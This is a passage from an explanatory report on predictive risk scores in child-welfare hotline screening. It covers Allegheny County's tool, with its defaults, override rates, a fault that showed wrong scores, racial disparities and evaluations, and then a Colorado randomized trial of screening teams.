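When a protocol applies, the screener sees its name instead of the score. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and there is no default. If a boy scores 14 and his sister 18, the default is to investigate. If they score 6 and 9, their scores are low enough for the low-risk protocol, but the sister is too young for it, so the screener sees the higher score, 9, and no default.

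Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gives different cut-offs, with the high-risk protocol starting at 17 and the low-risk protocol covering only scores below 11. The county has changed its rules several times, so both descriptions may have been right when they were published.

The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Before August 2016, screeners mostly gathered information for the supervisor. The supervisor can override either default, and the county says supervisors do so "regularly". If there is a child under 4 in the home, someone first visits the family to see whether an investigation is needed. If the supervisor screens the report in, a different caseworker investigates and never sees the score.

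### How often staff kept the default

The first version of the tool had only one default, which marked a report as a "mandatory screen-in" when a child's removal score was 18 or more, although the supervisor could still close the report. The county chose this cut-off to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse.

Staff screened in 61 percent of the reports with this flag between December 2016 and November 2018, and 63 percent in the tool's first year. The rate also depends on which reports one counts. The county cites an early study that found overrides in only about a quarter of flagged reports.

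In the other 39 percent of cases, a supervisor decided to close a flagged report. A report counted as agreement with the tool if the screener doubted the flag but recommended an investigation anyway, or if the screener recommended closing the report and the supervisor refused. The screeners' own rate of disagreement could therefore be higher or lower than 39 percent, and the county hasn't published it.

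The need for a supervisor's approval also added little, because supervisors already made the final decision on every discretionary report. The extra burden of overriding a flag was mainly paperwork. Staff had to write down a reason, and the county documented and reviewed the overrides. This was a greater burden than Kentucky's judges faced, but supervisors still overrode the flag in about four cases out of ten.

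The 61 percent doesn't measure the flag's influence either. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) scored reports that predated the tool and found that staff had screened in 58 percent of those it would have flagged, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the flag.

Staff have followed the defaults more often since then. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared decisions from the 19 months before the tool with decisions from October 2019 into the pandemic, when both protocols were in force. They applied the newer version's scores to both periods. The table shows the share of children in discretionary reports whom staff screened in:

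| Score group | Before any tool | From October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% |
| High | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

Staff kept the default for about 82 percent of children under the high-risk protocol and 81 percent under the low-risk one. These are percentages of children, while the 61 percent is a percentage of reports, so large families have more weight in the later figures. The evaluation also includes children whose families already had an open case, about 15 percent of the total, and staff may have had no real choice about some of them.

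The high-risk protocol probably caused much of the change. Before the tool, staff treated the top two groups almost identically. Afterward, the screen-in rate rose by 31 percentage points in the top group, where the protocol made screening in the default, and by 1 point in the second group. If staff had only been learning from the scores, the second group's rate should have changed more. Rates fell in the lower groups, where staff may have trusted the low scores or may have made room for the extra investigations at the top.

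The default also covers more families than it used to. From December 2016 to July 2018, the flag appeared on about 10 percent of the reports that staff could decide. The high-risk protocol later covered about 25 percent of the children in such reports. One high-scoring child puts the whole household over the cut-off, which may explain why three of the twenty scores cover a quarter of the children.

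Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes over time could have affected the result, and more than three years separate the two periods. The county decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, though *Better Together?* (2025) reports one of a similar tool in another county.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

The AFST queries the county's records when the screener asks for a score. Until February 2019, a fault made some queries return zero when the records contained something else, so the model could score a parent with several jail bookings as if they had none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could open the records themselves and see the correct entries.

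De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study whether staff follow a score when it is wrong, since nobody could ethically set up such an experiment with real children. They reran the model on the corrected records and compared the score the screener saw for each report with the one the screener should have seen. Most pairs were equal or close. Some differences were not caused by the fault, because a case file can change after the call, for example when staff identify a different adult as the suspected abuser.

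The researchers used data from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports with no displayed score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports.

They first checked whether the tool had changed decisions at all. Staff screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after August 2016, but they chose different ones. They investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. Among reports whose correct score called for the flag, the screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a sharp jump in the month the tool arrived. (The 71 percent is higher than the 61 percent above because it includes reports that deserved a flag but didn't get one, and leaves out those that had a flag by mistake.)

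They then compared decisions on correct and incorrect scores:

- Staff screened in 66 percent of all the reports that displayed the flag, but only 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. The 66 percent includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags was more than 9 points.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent when the score was too low and around 30 percent when it was correct or too high.
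- Among reports that deserved the flag, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.
- Scores that were too high made little difference, except in the top group, where staff screened in fewer of the families whose real score was lower.

Decisions therefore followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Investigators, who saw neither score, also tended to confirm the staff's choices. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of the families for whom that score was too low and for about 15 percent of the others.

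De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could recognize and override many wrong scores. They found no sign of automation bias, the habit of following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. But staff could have produced the same pattern of decisions without noticing any errors, because the correct score and the judgment of a screener who has read the records are both based on those records. A screener who never looked at the displayed score would still have screened in more of the families with long records, and those decisions would have looked like corrections.

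The launch-month jump suggests that staff did not ignore the tool entirely, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the flag caused the rise from 58 to 71 percent, the rate for reports that should have been flagged but weren't would have stayed nearer 58 percent. Instead, staff screened in those reports about as often as the flagged ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the jump to the tool because they saw no other policy change at the time. But the county lists two that came with it: screeners began making recommendations, and the county limited mandatory home visits to families with children under 4, where the cutoff had been 7. Either could have changed which families staff investigated.

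The study can't show what the staff were thinking. A correct score is only what the model would have produced with the right data, which isn't necessarily the correct decision. Staff investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake. They might have investigated many of these families anyway, but the researchers couldn't tell how many because they couldn't reproduce the fault in the records from before the tool.

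In a county survey in February 2017, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. Half were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk. Judging by the percentages, only about 18 people answered. The county planned a way for staff to report surprising scores by July 2018, seven months before the fix.

### Senior and junior screeners

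All the screeners in the tool's first months had learned the job without it, so their ability to work around bad scores might not last as new people replaced them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 discretionary reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They sorted the 76 screeners into three groups:

| Group | Screeners | Share of reports |
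|---|---|---|
| Senior: at least 300 reports before the tool and 300 after | 11 | 41% |
| Junior: started after the tool, at least 300 reports | 16 | 34% |
| Temporary: everyone else | 49 | 25% |

Senior and junior screeners handled reports with similar scores, but at every score, senior screeners' reports were more likely to end in an investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova then compared reports with the same supervisor, month, allegations and family characteristics. Each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, that is a difference of about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

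Junior screeners' decisions thus tracked the score more closely, which would make sense if people who learned the job with the tool rely on it more. But the gap between the groups is small, and temporary screeners, who used the tool least, had results similar to those of senior screeners. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. If those cases were more worrying in ways the data don't record, that could explain why senior screeners' reports led to more investigations.

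The study also qualifies the earlier finding about wrong scores, because staff compensated well for scores that were too low but barely at all for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and the correct score for 14,475 of the reports. With the same controls, the chance of an investigation was 12 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points lower when it was too high.

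The fault may explain part of this difference. A screener who sees a jail record that the score seems to ignore has a specific reason to think the score is too low, while it is harder to notice that a score is too high. Staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Whatever the cause, human review gave less protection to families whose scores were too high.

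Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the errors. All three groups raised their screen-in rates by similar amounts when scores were too low. This is mildly reassuring about turnover, since people who had never worked without the tool responded much like those who had. But Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were really in danger, so they could study how closely decisions matched the score but not whether the decisions were good.

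### Guessing, rerunning and going along

The statistics can't show how screeners use the score day to day. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. Most had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had deliberately told staff little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

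Screeners tried to work out how the tool set its scores by guessing the score before generating it, sometimes as a game with colleagues. They also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's record mattered. They often guessed well, but some of their beliefs were wrong. Several thought that every extra person on a report raised the score, whereas extra children slightly lowered it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

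Staff who overrode the tool usually cited information it couldn't take into account. In one case, a high score seemed to come mostly from the father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative. Staff also discounted high scores that seemed to come from "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. These accounts support De-Arteaga and colleagues' idea that staff check the score against other information, though the interviews took place well after the county fixed the fault.

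Another source of disagreement was that most staff wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the tool predicts removal over two years. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. A screener who closes a high-scoring report may therefore accept the prediction and still think it is the wrong basis for the decision.

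Many staff found the score most useful when they were undecided or in a hurry. They mostly ignored middling scores, around 10 to 14, because a number like that didn't help them without an explanation. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports the same habit, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions.

Several staff members also described pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some felt they had crossed an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure staff assign most of the high-risk reports for investigation. Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment.

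Having to give a written reason added to the pressure. Staff found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Any replies they got often explained why the score had been right. Some had stopped giving feedback, and staff thought they now disagreed with the tool less often than before. If so, the rise in agreement from about 61 to 82 percent may partly reflect this pressure and not only better scores or stronger defaults.

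Staff may also have underestimated the tool's effect on them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. During the observation, the same person switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score and explained, "I have to recommend it." The screener apparently believed the score required this, although it wasn't high enough to trigger the protocol.

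Supervisors also faced some pressure not to investigate from caseworkers, who complained about having to carry out investigations that seemed pointless. Supervisors found it hard to justify the decisions to them because caseworkers don't see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

A study of thirteen people in one office can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers saw only 7 screeners' recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions that involved the tool. But the staff had little reason to invent the pressure, and admitting to it didn't make them look good.

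### Who makes the choice

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures allow only a rough estimate of how 100 reports pass through the system, because their evaluation counts children at some steps and reports at others.

| What governs the decision | Reports | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| State law requires an investigation | 18 | 18 |
| High-risk protocol | 21 | 17 |
| Low-risk protocol | 7 | 1 |
| Score displayed, no default | 49 | 21 |
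| No score recorded | 5 | 1 |

The law settles 18 of the 100 reports before anyone looks at a score. The protocols set a default for another 28, of which 21 are high-risk and 7 are low-risk, and supervisors reject the default in about 5 of them. Staff decide the remaining 54 with no default. At the rates from before the tool, staff would have screened in about 11 of the 21 high-risk reports instead of 17, and about 2 of the 7 low-risk ones instead of 1. If the protocols caused the whole change, they altered the result for about 7 reports in 100.

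Screeners have the least formal authority in the process, but they influence both the score and the supervisor. They decide which relatives to add to the file and how to classify the allegation, and the model uses both. One worker admitted to holding back on allegations that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Supervisors also rely on the screener's account of the call, which contains most of the information the tool can't use.

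Supervisors sign every discretionary decision, but they work within choices made by the county's managers, who set the cut-offs and age limits, select the default and review the overrides. Managers can change any of these without a vote of the legislature, and a small change could affect many families. Staff screened in 53 percent of the children just below the threshold for the high-risk protocol and 82 percent of those it covered. If the county extended the protocol to 10 more reports in every 100, and staff treated them like the ones it already covers, about 3 more families per 100 reports would face an investigation.

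## Allegheny County: racial gaps, results and the dispute over the tool

Black people make up about 13 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. Before the AFST, staff also screened in those reports more often than reports about white children. Critics expected a model trained on the county's records to make these disparities worse. Two research teams have since reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One concluded that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity, and the other that the tool reduced the disparity in staff decisions.

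### Staff without the tool and the tool without staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied decisions from the tool's first two years. They calculated that if the score alone had decided which families to investigate, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the decisions made by staff, who could see the score, the difference was 9 points.

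Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 discretionary reports from before and after the tool arrived. Before August 2016, staff screened in reports about Black children 10.9 points more often than reports about white children. Afterward the gap was 3.3 points smaller. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.)

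Cheng's team compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's team compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't. Both findings can be right. For example, an invented county receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. The table shows how many families are investigated under each arrangement.

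| Who decides | Black, high score (40) | Black, low score (60) | White, high score (20) | White, low score (80) | All Black | All white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 26 | 21 | 10 | 24 | 47 | 34 | 13 |
| Staff with the tool | 28 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| Tool alone | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Before the tool, staff investigated 65 percent of high-scoring Black families and 50 percent of high-scoring white families. With the tool they investigate 70 percent of both, so the overall racial gap in investigation rates narrows. A rule that investigated every high-scoring family and nobody else would widen that gap to 20 points, because more of the Black families have high scores. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their data, including that decisions made with the tool were somewhat less unequal than earlier ones made without it.

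The 20-point figure depends on a rule that the county never adopted, so Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical. It is still relevant because, according to Cheng's team, the author Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, worry that a county short of money might one day let such a tool decide alone.

It is also unclear how much credit the staff deserve for the smaller gap. In interviews, they told Cheng's team that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool left out. But almost any loosening of the link between score and decision would shrink a gap that comes from the scores, and deciding every report at random would eliminate it. The study of wrong scores is better evidence that staff exercised judgment, because it found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Departing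 from a tool doesn't always reduce disparities, as Kentucky's bail judges showed.

### Where the gap narrowed

Most of the change that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among families with scores of 18 to 20, where the high-risk protocol usually makes investigation the default. The racial gap in that group was 9.2 points before the tool and shrank by 6.0 points. The researchers scored older reports with the newest version of the model so that scores would be comparable over time.

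The numbers differ from the ones the county publishes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the tool cut the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 points and the removal gap from 4.3 to 1.2. The county's figures come from a draft that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) circulated under nearly the same title.

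| Gap between Black and white children | 2023 draft | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all discretionary reports | 10.9, cut by 2.0 | 10.9, cut by 3.3 |
| Investigation, same score and similar reports | 5.9, cut by 2.7 | 6.4, cut by 3.1 |
| Investigation, highest scores | 10.6, cut by 8.8 | 9.2, cut by 6.0 |
| Removal within three months | 4.3, cut by 3.1 | 3.5, cut by 1.7 |

The draft's highest group contained only scores of 19 and 20, and its data ran to the end of 2020. The article adds scores of 18 to that group and uses data only through September 2019, which keeps the pandemic out of the comparison.

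The change in the removal figures is more important. The draft counted removals only among investigated reports, and the tool changes which reports are investigated. Suppose staff investigate 100 Black families and courts remove children from 10 of them. If staff then investigate 50 more families without any further removals, the rate falls from 10 percent to about 7, although the same children have left home. The article avoids this problem by counting removals among all discretionary reports. It also uses abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. The 1.7-point reduction is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weaker evidence than the investigation result.

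The researchers think the gap narrowed mainly because the tool added high-risk white families to those under investigation, not because the county left more Black families uninvestigated. As evidence, they cite a drop in the share of reports that staff closed and that were followed by a removal within six months, from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation with no substantiated allegation also fell, from 21.7 to 17.8 percent for white children and from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black children. Among reports with the highest scores, however, more investigations ended without a removal than before.

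The team concludes that the tool helped children of both races. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that children who were removed needed to be, and that investigating a family needlessly does much less harm than missing a child in danger. Many of the tool's opponents dispute both.

The researchers also estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same likelihood of future maltreatment. They measured maltreatment by whether a child who stayed home entered foster care within six months. That outcome can't be observed for families that staff investigated, so the researchers calculated a range for the gap. It was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 after.

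The timing of changes in the racial gap supports the idea that the protocol mattered. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, much as the effects of the recommendations in Kentucky and Virginia wore off. Among the highest scores, where staff face a default and managers review overrides, the gap stayed narrower.

Rittenhouse's team, like the researchers who studied the wrong scores, knew of no other change in screening at the time, but the rules for home visits also changed. One new rule, from late 2016, required staff to visit any family with four or more reports in two years and no investigation. If Black families met that condition more often, the rule could have affected the gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap shrank most where the protocol applied.

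### Accuracy, workload and consistency

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the tool's first version. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted an investigation as accurate if the agency took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

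| | Black children, before | Black children, after | White children, before | White children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 53.1% | 50.3% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Accurate, if screened in | 47.3% | 47.5% | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate, if screened out | 84.4% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Accuracy among all screened-in children rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent. It jumped by about 10 points at the start, then fell by about half a point a month. The evaluators estimate that staff correctly chose about 24 more children for investigation each month, almost all of them white.

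These figures fit Rittenhouse's account, in which the tool found white families that staff had been missing. They also cast some doubt on the claim that staff had been too quick to investigate Black families. If staff had needed less reason to investigate a Black family than a white one, investigations of Black families should have led to action less often, but before the tool they led to action more often. This isn't conclusive, because the investigators who decided on further action could also have been harsher toward Black families.

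Accuracy for reports that staff closed fell slightly, most clearly among Black children. The lower age limit for routine home visits, introduced at the same time, may have contributed. The share of children screened in fell from 48.2 to 46.2 percent. That share had been falling before the tool and stopped falling afterward, so the county may have investigated more families than it would have without the tool.

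The county had also hoped that a common score would make screeners' decisions more alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change among the 11 screeners with enough reports to compare, though they had too few to detect a modest one. Rittenhouse's team found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners. But the team included anyone with at least 20 reports in each period, and a gap based on so few reports can be large by chance.

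### The second evaluation

The Stanford team's second evaluation covered 17 months from late October 2019. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarized the results in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). Staff screened in 82 percent of children under the high-risk protocol. Across all scores, the chance that staff would screen in a report rose by only 2 percentage points. New reports about the same children became less common, except in the highest-risk group.

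The share of investigated children whose families had a case opened fell by 8 points, apparently reversing the first evaluation's main gain. The county reasonably attributes the drop to other policy changes, since the share fell almost as much, proportionally, for abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect.

Removals after an investigation also fell. The county suggests that the tool may have contributed, because the fall for abuse reports was smaller and not statistically significant. But there were far fewer abuse reports, which makes a real fall harder to detect, and the summary doesn't include a test of whether the two falls differed. About a year of the 17 months was during the pandemic.

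The summary describes the findings on race from the second evaluation, Rittenhouse's draft and a Colorado trial as being in "striking alignment". It says that in the second evaluation the tool's introduction eliminated 32 percent of the racial gap in investigations and the entire gap in removals. Neither change was statistically significant, though the narrowing of the gap in opened cases was. Two of the three studies use records from the same county, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between separate places would be.

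### Who built the tool and who paid

In 2014 the county asked for proposals, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, was also on it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists what the first version cost:

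| Contractor | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland University of Technology | Design of the model | $500,000 |
| Stanford University | Impact evaluation | $310,000 |
| Deloitte | Technology | $280,000 |
| Hornby Zeller Associates | Evaluation of how staff adopted the tool | $95,424 |

The Stanford researchers did not help build the tool, but the county chose them and paid for their work. They still published unflattering results, such as the fading gain in accuracy.

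Rittenhouse's study has closer ties to the tool. The county's 2023 summary calls it independent, although two of its three authors built the tool, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. They disclose these ties. The county didn't commission the study, and Rittenhouse, who led it, had support from an ethics institute at the University of California, San Diego. The results deserve attention because the method is sound and the published version is less favorable to the tool than the draft was. They would be more convincing if a team with no stake in the tool repeated the analysis. Outside researchers can apply to the county for the data.

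Cheng's team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, had no role in designing the tool, but it relied on the county for records and access to staff. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers who studied the wrong scores, had earlier written a paper with Vaithianathan about developing the tool.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that the tool predicts what the child-protection system will do, which may differ from what will happen to a child. Similarly, one of the county's screeners told Kawakami's team that the agency's involvement itself makes a removal more likely. The county replies that a judge orders each removal and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the agency, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency.

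The reply is only partly convincing, because a judge rules on the cases the agency brings, using evidence the agency gathered. A better answer is that the score also predicts harm recorded outside the child-welfare system. The builders matched scores to hospital records and found that 0.65 percent of children with the highest removal score had gone to hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. Scores also rose with hospital visits for many other kinds of injury. This suggests that high scores identify children in serious trouble, but it doesn't show that an investigation would help them.

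The score's accuracy is moderate. The county lowered the original model's reported AUC for removals to 0.70 after finding a fault in how the builders had split the data. That is similar to the better bail scores. The county makes a stronger argument by comparing the model with earlier staff decisions. Staff had closed one in four of the reports that the model would have flagged, and had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, of which only 1 percent led to a removal.

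Another objection is that the county has more records on poorer families, so more facts can raise or lower their scores. A parent who gets drug treatment through a public program appears in the county's data, for example, while a parent who pays a private clinic doesn't. According to Cheng and colleagues, the second version of the tool uses birth records instead of public assistance records. It still uses public mental health, drug treatment and jail records.

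The tool also uses past reports, including those that investigators judged unfounded, because they help predict removal. When the county described the first version, the law required the county to delete unfounded reports after about 16 months. Until a false report was deleted, it could raise a family's score.

The county left race out of the model because including it didn't improve accuracy. It acknowledges that other facts, such as criminal history, can carry racial bias into the score. Its main defense is that screeners were already supposed to look up the same records. Before the tool, they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and managers couldn't tell whether they had looked.

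Some design choices can look technical but are matters of policy, such as scoring a household by its highest-scoring child. If each child has a 20 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, and the scores are unrelated, a household with three children has a 49 percent chance of reaching the cut-off. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real difference between large and small families is smaller, but the rule still makes large families more likely to face the high-risk protocol. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports about Black children tend to involve more children.

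A defender could answer that staff make one decision for the whole household, and that an average score would hide the child most at risk. That is a reasonable argument about policy. The same is true of the protocols, which reflect the county's view that missing a high-risk child is worse than investigating a family needlessly. Removing the high-risk default would probably undo much of the narrowing in the racial gap, while keeping it means investigating more high-scoring families of every race. Whether keeping it is worthwhile depends on how investigations affect children, which Rittenhouse is studying separately using families near the protocol's cut-off.

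### Outside scrutiny and the tool in 2026

The Associated Press published an investigation of the tool in April 2022. That year Oregon's human services department stopped using its own child-welfare algorithm after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California's social services department had already abandoned plans for such a tool, partly for similar reasons.

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into complaints that Allegheny's tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The report described no finding that the county had broken the law.

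The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published its own analysis of the county's data, *The Devil is in the Details*, the same year. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the ACLU found higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The finding about race is compatible with Rittenhouse's, because a gap can shrink without closing. None of the evaluations of the tool's effects described here compared disabled and non-disabled families, so they can't be used to test the finding about disability.

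Before the launch, the county also commissioned an ethics review from the academics Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. They were comparing the tool with earlier practice, but many opponents object to the scale of child-welfare investigations whether or not a score is used.

The tool remains in use. In late October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described it on its website as supporting screeners and supervisors, and said the department had advised other places considering similar models. On the same page, the department said the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In its 2024 review of the evidence, it described the predicted outcome more exactly, as safety problems serious enough for a judge to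 order the child's removal (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

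## Screening teams in Colorado and transcripts of their discussions

At least two Colorado counties have adopted scores like Allegheny's from the same developers, but without any default decision. A small team decides what to do with each report and can consider the score along with other information.

Studies of these teams in two counties produced results that seem hard to reconcile. In one, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when teams could see the risk score, although they did not investigate high-scoring families more often. In the other, researchers recorded the teams' meetings and found that the score almost never changed anyone's mind.

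### A score the team could leave closed

*Better Together?* (revised February 2026), by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a randomized trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams meet there each weekday morning to go through new reports. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor, from a pool of about 170 workers. Someone reads out the hotline worker's account of the call, others look up the family's history, and one person types notes. The team talks until everyone agrees. The teams investigate about 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally.

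As in Allegheny, the score predicts removal from home within two years. The chance of removal is 48 percent at a score of 20, 14 percent at 15 and below 0.5 percent at 1. The score relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and leaves out the new allegation. Its AUC is 0.76.

Managers encouraged teams to open the score, but teams faced no consequences if they didn't. The score came with no recommendation, so teams never had to override a default or explain why they departed from it. State law also limited how far they could follow the score. Teams had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and they could not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

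The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it appeared, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams could see the score for only one group. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. When a score was available, the team wrote it down in 73 percent of cases, about equally often for high and low scores. Teams probably used the score more often than that, because they could look at it without noting it.

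### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation. To find out what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills matched them to statewide hospital records. They counted visits from 30 days after the report onward, using six kinds of visit that other research links to abuse or neglect. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

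| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 21 percent fall in injury visits, the trial's best-known result, is compatible with anything from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. An index of harm that averages the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes before the trial but not a way of combining them. Most other ways of combining them give similar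 results, though a plain count of visits gives a weaker one (p = 0.10).

They also report that the share of children with the most extreme harm fell from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent. The drop is large, but the group is the top 1 percent of the sample, or about 47 children. They calculate that the tool saved the government more than it cost, but this assumes about 20 fewer maltreated children, a number from the same small group.

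Families don't seem to have avoided hospitals, because total visits barely changed. New reports and removals showed no clear change either, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on removals.

The random assignment also had errors. In the first few months, a fault overwrote some children's group assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. The repair in March 2021 moved 80 children from the group without a score into the group with one. It also made large families with no mother on file more likely to get a score. Three siblings in such a family had a one-in-eight chance of going without a score, when it should have been one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for family size, and the two groups look alike on the facts they could check. Under the worst assumption about the 80 children, the fall in the harm index shrinks to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant.

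### Better outcomes without following the score

Teams that saw the scores did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, even though higher scores went with more harm in the hospital records. Teams investigated about 30 percent of children at nearly every score, whether or not they could see it.

This may be partly because the new allegation, which the score leaves out, often determines whether a team can or must investigate. Many high-scoring families also had an open case or a recent investigation. In the previous year, child protection had investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score, and another visit might have added little.

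Teams could still make better choices by picking different children at the same score. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at children whose reports the teams closed. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk at the start, so if closed cases in one group later had less harm, the teams in that group must have been better at telling which children were safe. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a result just short of statistical significance.

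The investigators' findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11 percent when it had one. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the hospital data and because the investigators normally didn't see the score.

The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Teams closed 70 percent of the cases, so if the closed cases were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the investigated ones must have been about 0.14 more at risk (0.06 × 70 ÷ 30). Yet the investigated children also ended up with slightly less harm than those in the other group, so each investigation would have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before. For comparison, children the county removed during the trial had 0.46 standard deviations more harm than other children. A few extreme cases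 could produce such a gain, but some of it may be luck.

### What the teams talked about

Grimon and Mills think the score freed teams from piecing together the family's history, so that they could consider the new allegation in light of it. They looked for signs of this in the teams' notes, using a program to sort the notes by topic. The topics predicted whether a team had seen the score barely better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.55), so the discussions changed only a little.

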